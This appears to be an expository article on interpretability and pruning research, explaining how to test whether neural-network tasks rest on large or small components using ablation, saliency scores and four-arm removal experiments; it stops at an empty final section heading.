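# Large and small components in neural networks: which ones carry task performance

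## What it means for a task to rest on large or small components

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function performs a task well, such as predicting the next word of a text or naming the object in a photograph. After training, a researcher can divide the network into components and measure the size of each one. A component may be a single weight, a group of weights, or a pattern in the values the network computes as it produces an answer. However the network is divided, its components differ a lot in size, sometimes by factors of thousands. For some kinds of component and some tasks, performance depends on the large components and the small ones are leftovers from training, but this isn't true in every case.

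### The transformer and its loss

Much of the evidence comes from transformers, the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running sum is called the residual stream.

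A block contains two main layers. The attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens by scoring how relevant each one is to the current token and adding up their contributions, weighted by relevance. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), or feedforward layer, works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (in the original design, one that turns negative values into zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The values between the two matrices are the neurons. A normalisation step before each layer rescales the vector to keep its values in a workable range, and after the last block a final matrix converts the stream into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In the original transformer, the stream had 512 numbers per token and the MLP had 2,048 neurons, so each MLP matrix held about a million weights.

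The usual measure of how well a language model predicts is its loss. This is the average of $-\ln p$ over all positions in a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 nats and a perplexity of 4, as if it were picking evenly among four candidates. An extra 0.01 nats raises perplexity by about 1%, and an extra nat multiplies it by 2.7. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns that perplexity depends on how the text is split into tokens, which makes it awkward to compare different models. Comparing one model with itself, before and after removing a component, avoids this problem.

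### Components that have a size

The simplest component is a single weight, and its magnitude is its absolute value: a weight of −0.9 is larger than one of 0.002.

Singular value decomposition treats a matrix as a whole and rewrites it as a sum of simpler operations. Each operation takes the part of the input that lies along one direction, multiplies it by a factor called the singular value, and outputs the result along a corresponding output direction. A matrix with singular values 10 and 0.1 makes a signal along the first input direction ten times stronger and shrinks a signal along the second to a tenth of its size. *Beyond Components* applies this decomposition to attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer) and MLPs, and reports independent computations inside units that earlier work had treated as indivisible.

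Weights stay fixed after training, while activations, the values the network computes, change with every input. An activation dimension is one of the 512 numbers in the stream, such as the 37th, and its size can be measured by its typical absolute value. Principal component analysis uses different axes. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most over a set of texts. Each later component is the direction of most remaining variation, and a component's size is the variance along it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found up to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component because of massive activations, which are values thousands of times larger than typical in a few dimensions at a few tokens.

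Connections between layers also have sizes, even when the network doesn't store them as numbers. Every layer adds its output to the same stream that later layers read. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that one can therefore multiply the output matrix of an early layer by the input matrix of a later one to get the direct linear effect of the first on the second. The entries of that product are called virtual weights. The shortest path runs directly from the input token to the output probabilities, and a virtual weight on it can capture the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

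The changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights can also be ranked by size. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on narrower data, and each change is the new weight minus the old one. If a weight goes from 0.300 to 0.304, the component is 0.004, even though the weight itself is much larger.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature, unlike these components, is supposed to mean something to a person. It is a direction in activation space that represents one recognisable property of the input, such as a curve in an image or the grammatical number of a noun. Its size on a given input is how strongly the activation vector points along that direction. In language models, it seems to be rare for a neuron to represent exactly one feature.

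In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation and tested it in a small network. The network compresses a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions, $h = Wx$, and tries to recover the list as $\text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. With five features and two dimensions, which features the network stores depends on how often they are active. If they are active nearly all the time, the network gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three. If each feature is usually zero, the network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not all at right angles, which is called superposition.

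Five features can share two dimensions if their directions are spread evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours each get a false reading of 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and the two features further away get −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative $b$ can remove the 0.31. These false readings, called interference, become a problem when several features are active together and the readings add up, which seldom happens if each feature is rarely active. Interference also affects connections. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) argues that overlapping features force the weights between them to overlap, so that some virtual weights, called interference weights, are useless or harmful by-products.

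A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separate network that tries to undo the overlap. It takes an activation vector $x$ and computes from it a much longer list $a$, in which most entries are zero. It then rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ by adding up one learned direction for each nonzero entry. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, give the standard training objective as

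$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|a\|_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total activity in $a$, which pushes most entries to zero. The usual length of the list is reported to be 16 to 128 times the dimension of the model. Other designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest entries, 64 at a time in the main experiments of Delisle and Tan. Each learned direction is only a candidate feature, because the objective has no term for what the model does with the activations afterwards, so a direction can be very useful for rebuilding $x$ but matter little to the model's answer.

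### Taking components away

To find out what a component does for a task, researchers ablate (remove) it and run the network again. They can do this by setting the component to zero, to its average, or to the value it takes on some other input. The component's importance is the resulting rise in loss or fall in task score. Sensitivity instead measures how much the output or loss changes when the component is changed by a small fixed amount. Loss curvature is a third quantity, which describes how fast the loss climbs along a direction in weight space, normally averaged over data.

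Replacing an activation vector $h$ with $h - (h \cdot v)v$, where $v$ is a direction of length 1, removes the component of $h$ along $v$, so later layers can't use it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment that did this at all 80 layers of a language model, for a direction tied to one particular kind of response and, as a comparison, for a random direction. Removing the random direction changed the wording of 42 out of 50 completions in one run and 44 out of 50 in another, but the behaviour persisted. Removing the chosen direction eliminated most of the behaviour, but 9 cases remained in the first run and 5 in the second, so the behaviour also depended on something else.

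Pruning is ablation on a large scale. It involves setting many weights to zero in order of some score, often smallest absolute value first, and measuring the loss as more weights are removed.

Removing components one at a time can wrongly suggest that a task depends on none of them. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports on a recurrent network (an older design that carries a hidden state from step to step) that judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on context. Regression found axes in the hidden state that tracked each of these variables, yet deleting any single axis changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Each axis carried information about the task, but the network could do without that copy of it.

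The remedy is to remove components in groups and test whether a group is both sufficient and necessary for the task. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this for small groups of neurons and channels in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They froze everything outside the group at its average value and checked that the model could still do the task, which showed that the group was sufficient. Then they deleted only the group and checked that the model failed, which showed that the group was necessary.

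### Two questions and four possible answers

We can ask how many components a task needs and whether those components are the large ones. A task is sparse in one kind of component if it needs only a few of them, and dense if it needs many. Both words also have other meanings. A "weight-sparse" network is one whose weights are mostly zero, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) applies "dense" to SAE features that are active very often.

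The most natural experiment is to delete the largest components and see whether the model breaks. If it does, some of the deleted components were necessary, but this doesn't show whether they could perform the task without any of the small ones. Necessity and sufficiency are easy to confuse here, but separating them gives four cases, each of which would look different in a removal experiment.

| | The needed components are the large ones | The needed components are not especially large |
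|---|---|---|
| **The task needs few** | Deleting the few largest wrecks the task. Keeping only those few preserves it. | Deleting the largest does little. A search by importance finds a short list, scattered through the size ranking, that does the task alone. |
| **The task needs many** | The small ones can go at almost no cost. The large ones are numerous, and performance slides steadily as they go too. | Deleting the small ones together ruins the task, even if each alone hardly matters. No short list, of large components or any others, is enough. |

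Real results tend to meet only part of a cell's requirements. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* comes close to the top-left cell. Its method adds a 24-dimensional side channel to an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The channel ends up holding the top principal components and the outlier dimensions, and removing its contents damages next-token prediction. This shows that a few large directions are necessary, which is half of what the cell requires.

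Other experiments help show whether a task rests on few or many components (the row), but not whether those components are large or small (the column). In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), disabling the 0.1% of neurons most important for one task hurt other tasks in the same domain far more than tasks elsewhere. The paper ranked neurons by importance, so the result doesn't show whether those neurons were large. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026) gives a clearer sign that a task can rest on few components. In a classification task with 128 relevant directions, deleting the top 15 did more harm than deleting all 128 when the model had two to five examples to learn from, and deleting the other 113 slightly improved accuracy.

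A task can also rest on both large and small components of a single network. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), which despite its title ranks individual weights rather than neurons, found little overlap between the largest weights and the ones that accuracy depended on. The top 0.1% by size were an exception, because retraining could not fully repair the damage from removing them.

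The answer also depends on how the network is divided into components. Suppose a task uses one direction in a 512-dimensional residual stream, and that direction has equal weight on all 512 coordinates. Ablating directions would show that the task rests on one component, while ablating coordinates would show that it rests on 512 small ones, each carrying about 0.2% of the signal. Both results are correct. There is no general reason to prefer the coordinates. Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021 that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour. "Sparse" and "dense" therefore only make sense relative to a specified kind of component.

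### Whether a person can read the result

This matters most to interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a network arrives at its outputs. The row of the grid determines whether a person can hold a full explanation in mind. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, compares the few dozen connections per neuron in such a model with the thousands in an ordinary one. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One early neuron detects any opening quote, and a second tells single from double. A later attention head finds the position that the first neuron marked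 and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. A person can check every step, and each circuit the team interpreted by hand took about one researcher-day. In ordinary models with the same loss, the circuits for such tasks were about 16 times larger.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which predictions rest on many small components. Its transformer has one layer and 2.9 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Written out as virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, the model has about 331 million connections. Tens of millions remain even after filtering out the ones that do nothing useful, which is too many for anyone to read. A list of the twenty strongest connections behind a prediction might describe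 each one correctly, but it would leave out most of what produces the prediction, and a reader couldn't tell that from the list.

The column also has a practical use, because it helps researchers decide where to start looking. Sorting components by size takes little computation, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it as a first screening step, though they warn that a later layer may cancel a large component. Starting at the top of the sorted list makes sense if the task needs the large components, but if the components it needs are scattered through the ranking, a researcher who starts there can spend days explaining components that the task never uses.

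## Choosing a measure of importance

A component's importance depends on the rest of the network and the task as well as on its size. A weight of 5 has no effect if its input is zero on all the texts being tested, while a weight of 0.01 can matter a lot if its input is large and later layers amplify what it adds. A measure of importance therefore has to combine a component's size with how strongly the loss responds to changes in it.

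### Estimating the cost of removing a weight

Suppose one weight changes by a small amount $\delta$ and all the others stay fixed. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve from its slope and bend at one point, gives the change in loss:

$$\Delta L \approx g\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}h\,\delta^2$$

Here $g$ is the gradient (the slope of the loss at the weight's current value) and $h$ is the curvature (how fast that slope changes). Removing a weight of value $w$ means moving it to zero, so $\delta = -w$. At a minimum of the loss the slope is zero, which leaves

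$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}h\,w^2$$

The formula multiplies half the curvature by the square of the weight, so removing a weight of 1 with curvature 0.01 raises the loss by 0.005. Removing a weight of 0.1 with curvature 4 raises it by 0.02, four times as much, because the squared weight is 100 times smaller but the curvature is 400 times higher. Sorting by size would therefore put these two weights in the wrong order. Sorting by curvature alone would also go wrong, since removing a weight of 0.001 with curvature 100 raises the loss by only 0.00005. Sorting by size gives the right order when all the weights have about the same curvature.

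Le Cun, Denker and Solla introduced this estimate in *Optimal Brain Damage* as a way to shrink networks, and called it the saliency of a weight. They tried it on a network with 2,578 adjustable parameters that recognised handwritten digits. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the error significantly less than deleting them in order of size, and random deletion did far worse than either. Size was therefore a useful guide to importance in this network, but saliency, which takes curvature into account, was a better one. The sum of the saliencies also predicted the rise in error well for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the parameters, but was too low after that.

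### What the estimate leaves out

The slope is zero at a minimum, but developers rarely train large language models all the way to one. Even a model at the minimum of its general training loss may not be at the minimum for a particular task, such as closing quotation marks. If the weight of 0.1 with curvature 4 also has a slope of 0.3, removing it changes the loss by $-0.03 + 0.02 = -0.01$. The model improves slightly, whereas the second-order term alone would suggest that it gets worse.

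Interactions between weights cause a different error. Suppose a network needs two weights that add up to 2, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$, and training has set both to 1. Each has curvature 1, so removing either one raises the loss by 0.5. Adding the two estimates predicts that removing both would raise the loss by 1, but it actually rises by 2. If the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - w_2)^2$ instead, removing either weight still raises it by 0.5, but removing both leaves it unchanged because the weights only cancelled each other.

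The Hessian matrix contains these interactions as second derivatives, one for every pair of weights. Le Cun and colleagues kept only its diagonal, which holds each weight's own curvature, because even their small network had a Hessian with about 6.5 million entries. The Hessian for an MLP matrix with a million weights would have a trillion entries.

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the whole matrix. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes weight number $q$ and adjusts all the others at the same time to limit the damage. The estimated cost becomes

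$$\frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

where $[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ is the diagonal entry for that weight in the inverse of the Hessian. Take two weights of 1, each with curvature 1, and an interaction term of 0.9 between them. Optimal Brain Damage puts the cost of deleting one at 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon raises the other weight by 0.9 to compensate, and the cost falls to 0.095.

Hassibi and Stork compared the methods on a nine-weight network that computed exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In the run they describe, magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each picked a different weight to delete. Retraining could not bring the error back to zero after the deletion chosen by magnitude or the one chosen by Optimal Brain Damage. After Optimal Brain Surgeon's deletion, the error was zero without retraining. Magnitude and Optimal Brain Damage did pick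 the correct weight in some other runs. The networks were tiny, but every problem they examined had large interaction terms, so there is little reason to expect the diagonal to be enough in general.

The Optimal Brain Surgeon score estimates the loss after a weight is removed and the other weights are adjusted to compensate. A weight can therefore score low even if the trained network uses it, because another could replace it. The score is suitable for making a model smaller, but explaining the existing model requires measuring the loss when the weight is removed and everything else is left unchanged.

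Both methods also rely on the shape of the loss at the weight's current value, while deletion moves the weight all the way to zero. Le Cun and colleagues named this, along with the missing interactions, as a reason their prediction failed after the first 30%. The estimate is least reliable for large weights, because they move the furthest, and large weights are one of the two groups being compared.

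### Size depends on how the network is written down

Two networks can compute the same function with very different weights. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias (the constant added to its input) by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network gives the same result for every input. An incoming weight of 0.1 becomes 1, and an outgoing weight of 0.5 becomes 0.05. The smaller weight is now the larger, although the network behaves the same. The saliency $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$ also stays the same, because when a weight grows by a factor of 10, its curvature $h$ falls by a factor of 100.

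Many current language models use smoother functions than ReLU in their MLPs, so the exchange isn't exact for them. Their attention layers do allow an exact exchange, however. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by a value matrix, adds up the results and multiplies the sum by an output matrix. Scaling the value matrix up by 10 and the output matrix down by 10 doesn't change what the head adds to the residual stream.

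In *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) tested how rescaling affects pruning in ResNet-18, an image classifier. When they randomly rescaled the trained network's neurons, pruning by magnitude selected a different set of weights, and test accuracy dropped sharply. They propose a score that rescaling doesn't change. To score a weight, they take every path from input to output that runs through it, multiply the absolute values of the weights on each path, and add up the products.

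On the network as trained, though, pruning by the new score and pruning by plain magnitude led to the same accuracy after retraining, at every pruning level from 10% to 80%. The scale that training produces is evidently not random. One likely reason is weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights. Among all rescaled versions of a neuron, the penalty is lowest when the incoming and outgoing weights have equal norm (the square root of the sum of squares). So weight sizes in an ordinary trained network can be informative, provided that nobody has rescaled it since. Some pruning pipelines do rescale the network when they fold the scaling factors of a normalisation step into the next matrix.

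Rotation is a larger freedom, because it affects how many weights seem to matter. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change what the model does, but it does change the individual weights in the surrounding matrices. Take a matrix with a single nonzero weight, and rotate its input and output axes by 45 degrees:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

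The operation is the same, but its sparse description, with one large weight, has become a dense one with four medium weights. The singular values are 2 and 0 in both cases, so they avoid the problem of rotation, although rescaling neurons still changes them.

The same freedom can also make a model easier to prune. *DenoiseRotator* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained rotations that leave a language model's output unchanged but concentrate the importance scores on fewer weights. Removing two of every four weights from LLaMA 3 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, then raised perplexity by 3.4 points instead of 8.1, even though the rotated and unrotated models computed the same function before pruning.

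*Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance* (2025) applies a similar idea to the hidden layers of fully connected networks, but it requires an activation function that commutes with rotation. An ordinary ReLU does not, because it acts on each neuron separately. This gives the hidden layer a fixed set of axes, one per neuron, so counting important neurons is less arbitrary than counting important coordinates in the residual stream.

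### Scores in order of cost

Magnitude can be computed from the weights alone. The other common scores also require data, and they take more computation as they account for more of a component's downstream effects.

| Score | Formula for a weight $w$ | What it requires | Effect of rescaling a ReLU neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | $\lvert w \rvert$ | The weights | Changes |
| Magnitude times input norm | $\lvert w \rvert \cdot \lVert x \rVert$ | Forward passes on sample data | Changes for incoming weights only |
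| Gradient times value | $\lvert g\,w \rvert$ | Forward and backward passes | None |
| Optimal Brain Damage | $\tfrac{1}{2}h\,w^2$ | One second derivative per weight | None in theory |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | $w^2 / (2[H^{-1}]_{qq})$ | The inverse of the full Hessian | None in theory |
| Measured ablation | Loss without $w$, minus loss with it | A separate evaluation for each weight | None |

Gonon and colleagues timed two of these scores on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Computing magnitude for the whole network took 1.4 milliseconds, while Optimal Brain Damage took 31 to 675 milliseconds, depending on how many images they processed at once. They also caution that rescaling affects curvature scores in practice, though not in theory.

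**Magnitude times input norm** corrects for inputs of different sizes. A weight of 0.1 whose input has a norm of 50 over the sample data scores 5, while a weight of 1 whose input has a norm of 1 scores 1. Gu and colleagues point out that Optimal Brain Damage would give the same ranking if it used the squared error in the layer's output instead of the model's loss. Deleting one weight changes that output by $w x$ for each token, so the total squared error is exactly $w^2 \lVert x \rVert^2$.

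This score measures error only at the layer's output, but errors of the same size there can do very different amounts of damage by the end of the network. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) showed this for directions in the residual stream in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*. They varied only the direction of a fixed-size error in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. The model's predicted probabilities generally changed more, as measured by KL divergence, when the error was in a direction to which they had estimated the output to be more sensitive.

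Their score for a direction $u$ has the same form as $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$:

$$(u^\top C u)\,(u^\top H u)$$

The importance of a direction $u$ can be measured using two factors, the average squared activation along $u$ and the curvature of the KL divergence along it. Removing 30% of one model's dimensions, chosen by activation size alone, raised its perplexity from 11.8 to 57.2. Choosing them using both factors raised it only to 30.1. The benefit varied between models. On Mistral 7B at the same level of pruning, using both factors reduced the KL divergence only from 0.98 to 0.91, so activation size was already a fairly good guide there.

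**Gradient times value**, $gw$, takes the rest of the network into account. It is a first-order estimate of how removing a weight would change the loss, and one backward pass computes it for every weight. It also measures sensitivity to a relative change. For example, if $gw = 0.02$, increasing the weight by 1% changes the loss by about 0.0002. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) uses this score to find tiny sets of weights whose removal breaks a model. At a minimum of the loss, however, the average gradient is zero, so averaging over the data before taking the absolute value gives every weight a score of zero.

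The score also fails when a component has saturated, meaning that small changes barely affect its output. For example, a sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With an input of 1 and a weight of 10, its output is 0.99995 and its slope is about 0.000045. Gradient times value therefore predicts that removing the weight will change the output by 0.00045, but the output falls to 0.5, a change over a thousand times larger. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses a second-order estimate partly because it helps with saturated gradients. Here the second-order term raises the prediction only to about 0.003, because it also depends on the curve's shape at a point where the curve is almost flat.

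**Curvature scores** are subject to the errors already described. Computing the full Hessian is impractical for a large model, so researchers use approximations such as K-FAC, which estimates a layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices.

**Measured ablation** makes no assumption about the shape of the loss, so it accounts for saturation and large steps. It also shows whether a component helps or harms performance. But testing every component takes a lot of computation. Le Cun and colleagues ruled it out as too laborious for their few thousand parameters, and even a tiny language model has far more connections to test.

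Each test also needs a lot of data. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a single connection typically improved predictions on some tokens and worsened them on others, so its average effect was hard to distinguish from zero. Suppose that removing a connection raises the loss by a millionth of a nat on average, while the effect on individual tokens varies with a standard deviation of 0.01. The standard error would fall to the size of the average effect after 100 million tokens, and to half that size after 400 million. The researchers therefore measured the connections in their worked examples over the whole training set, and only a random sample of the rest.

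A practical compromise is to rank components with a score that takes little compute, then measure the effect of removing a sample from every part of the ranking, including the bottom. The measurement is especially important when the question is whether the large components are the important ones, because every other score in the table has the weight as a factor. If the second factor poorly approximates how the loss responds, large weights will rank highest just because the score multiplies by their size.

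### Decoder weights that only cancel noise

Neuroscientists faced a related problem when they used linear decoders to interpret brain recordings. A linear decoder multiplies the measurement from each channel by a weight and adds up the results to predict something, such as which hand a person is imagining moving. The channels with the largest weights do not necessarily carry the signal.

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) use two channels to show why a large weight doesn't mean that a channel contains the signal. Channel 1 records the signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, $x_1 = s + d$. Channel 2 records only the disturbance, $x_2 = d$. The best decoder is $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $s$ exactly. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size, though channel 2 contains no signal.

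In their next example, the optimal decoder gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, even though channel 2 alone has a correlation of only 0.04 with the correct answer and channel 1 alone has 0.83. It does this because the noise in the two channels is correlated, so channel 2 helps to remove the noise from channel 1. The combined prediction reaches a correlation of 0.92.

Their remedy is to compute each channel's covariance with the decoder's output, which they call the activation pattern. In the heartbeat example, if the signal and the disturbance are independent, channel 2 has zero covariance with the recovered signal and no longer counts as important.

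Channel 2 is still important to the decoder as measured by ablation, because without it the output would be $s + d$, and a strong heartbeat would swamp the signal. The weights show how the decoder uses each channel and the pattern shows where the signal is, so a channel can be important by one measure and not by the other.

Researchers face the same choice when they train a linear decoder, or probe, on a language model's activations. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and inserted them into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They trained probes to predict which of these activations would lead to a correct answer. Across 150 probes on two models, the probes' activation patterns almost coincided with the difference between the average successful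 and unsuccessful activation (median cosine 0.99, where 1 means the same direction). The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was only 0.30 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B, or angles of more than 70 degrees. The activation dimensions with the largest probe weights would therefore be a poor guide to where successful and unsuccessful activations differ.

### Attention weights on small vectors

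Attention weights are popular as an explanation of model behaviour because they look like a ready-made importance score. For each token, a head's attention weights add up to 1, and the head's output is

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\, f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$ and $f(x_j)$ is that token's vector after the value and output matrices. The contribution of a token thus depends on the length of its vector as well as its weight. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives a simple example: a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2, twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

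*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured attention weights and the lengths of the transformed vectors they multiply in BERT, an early transformer language model, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The separator token that marks the end of a paragraph received very large attention weights, but its transformed vectors were short, so it contributed little. Across heads and positions, the rank correlation between its attention weight and its vector length was −0.69, so the two tended to cancel. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was −0.06. Rarer words also had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while average attention weight had almost no relation to word frequency, so BERT reduces the contribution of common words in a way that attention weights alone don't show.

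More recent language models show the same pattern at the start of the text, where many heads place most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found across several models that the sink's value vector was 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) found that setting the first token's value vector to zero in every head of two models barely reduced performance.

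The large attention weight may still be useful. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token, the other tokens share the remaining 0.1. Removing the first token from the calculation and rescaling the other weights to add up to 1 would make every other contribution ten times larger. Setting the first token's value vector to zero leaves those contributions unchanged. Removing the token would test whether the head needs somewhere to put spare attention, while zeroing the value vector tests whether the head gets any information from the token.

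## Designing the removal experiment

Small components are hard to test because each one may have too little effect to measure, even if together they supply most of the output. Suppose an activation vector has 1,000 coordinates, and the next layer outputs their sum. Ten coordinates have the value 0.5 and the other 990 have the value 0.01. Of the total output of 14.9, the ten large coordinates contribute 5 and the 990 small ones contribute 9.9.

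Removing the 990 small coordinates together lowers the output by 66%, even though they make up only about 4% of the vector's squared length. The ten large coordinates account for 2.5 of the total 2.6. Removing coordinates one at a time wouldn't reveal the small ones' combined effect, because losing any one of them lowers the output by less than 0.1%.

The small contributions add up here because they all have the same sign. If each were equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum would typically be only about 0.3 (0.01 times the square root of 990), and removing all the small components would barely matter. With a slight imbalance of 55% positive and 45% negative, the sum would be about 1. The sizes are identical in all these cases, so a researcher can only find out which case applies by removing the small components together.

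### Four arms

The researcher first decides what counts as a component, how to measure its size and how to score the task. After sorting the components by size, they run the model in four conditions, or arms:

1. Remove the largest components.
2. Remove the smallest components.
3. Keep only the largest components and remove everything else.
4. Remove a random set, and repeat this with many different sets.

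Each arm should cover the full range, from removing almost nothing to removing almost everything. In the example, this much output remains:

| Coordinates removed | Largest first | Smallest first | Random order (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 14.8 | 14.75 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| 500 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 7.45 |
| 990 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.15 |

Removing the 990 smallest coordinates is the same as keeping only the ten largest, so the "smallest first" column covers two of the arms. The bottom row shows that the ten largest produce only a third of the output by themselves. A researcher who stopped at 100 removals would miss this and might conclude that the large coordinates carry the task, because removing the smallest tenth reduces the output by 7% and removing the largest tenth reduces it by 40%.

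The random arm shows how much damage to expect from removing any set of the same size. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one attention head from a specialist model called UltraMedical lowered accuracy on one jargon task by 7.29%, far outside the range for random removals. On another task, removing any one of the five top-ranked components lowered accuracy by at most 0.13%, while one random removal lowered it by 1.10%. These results gave no sign that the top-ranked components mattered more than any others for that task.

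One random draw isn't enough. In the example, about nine out of ten random sets of ten coordinates contain no large ones, and removing such a set lowers performance by 0.1. Most of the remaining sets contain one large coordinate, and removing one of those lowers performance by 0.59.

The arms also need to be matched both by count and by total squared size. When they are matched by count, the large coordinates matter far more. Removing ten of them lowers performance by 5, while removing ten small ones lowers it by 0.1. When the arms are matched by total squared size, the small coordinates matter more. All 990 of them together have a squared size of 0.099, less than the 0.25 of a single large one, but removing them lowers performance by 9.9, compared with 0.5 for the large one.

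Both comparisons are correct. The count matters when someone has to read a list of components. Squared size matters when a simplified copy of the vector is judged by its reconstruction error, because a copy without the 990 small coordinates would have an error of only 4% but lose most of the output.

### Reading the pattern of results

Removing the largest components tests whether they are necessary, and keeping only those components tests whether they are sufficient. Suppose the model in the example answers correctly whenever its output reaches some threshold. Depending on the threshold and the signs of the small coordinates, the largest components can be necessary, sufficient, both, or neither.

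| Without the largest | With only the largest | What this supports | When it happens in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task fails | Task succeeds | The large components are necessary and sufficient | Small coordinates have random signs, threshold 4 |
| Task fails | Task fails | The large components are necessary, but the task needs others too | All signs positive, threshold 12 |
| Task succeeds | Task succeeds | The two groups are redundant, and either is enough | All signs positive, threshold 4 |
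| Task succeeds | Task fails | The other components are sufficient, and the largest are not necessary | All signs positive, threshold 7 |

If the large components are both necessary and sufficient, the researcher can find out whether the task needs a few of them or many by shrinking the group until the task fails. The largest components may be useful even when they are not necessary. For example, with a threshold of 7, the shortest list of coordinates that can do the task has 210 entries, the ten large ones and 200 small ones. Without the large ones, the shortest list has 700. The coordinates on a short list could also be scattered through the size ranking, so the researcher has to search by importance as well as by size before calling a task dense.

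The thresholds also show why an easy task can appear to need fewer components than a hard one. With a threshold of 4, accuracy stays perfect even after two thirds of the output is removed. Loss usually rises with such partial damage, so it makes sense to plot both.

Removing a single component from an intact network and restoring it to a damaged one can give different results. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains this with three types of logic gate. If an output needs both A and B (an AND gate), removing either one destroys it, but restoring only one has no effect. If A or B alone is enough (an OR gate), removing one has no effect, but restoring one brings the output back. If the contributions add up, as in the example, both tests detect every component.

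The difference can be large in real models. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) ranked attention heads both ways, using activations from a second prompt as the replacements. In OpenAI's GPT-2 small, the two rankings correlated at 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. With prompts that differed more, the correlation was about 0.5, and in a larger model it fell as low as 0.10. Ranking components by one method therefore doesn't show that the other would select the same ones.

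### What to put in a component's place

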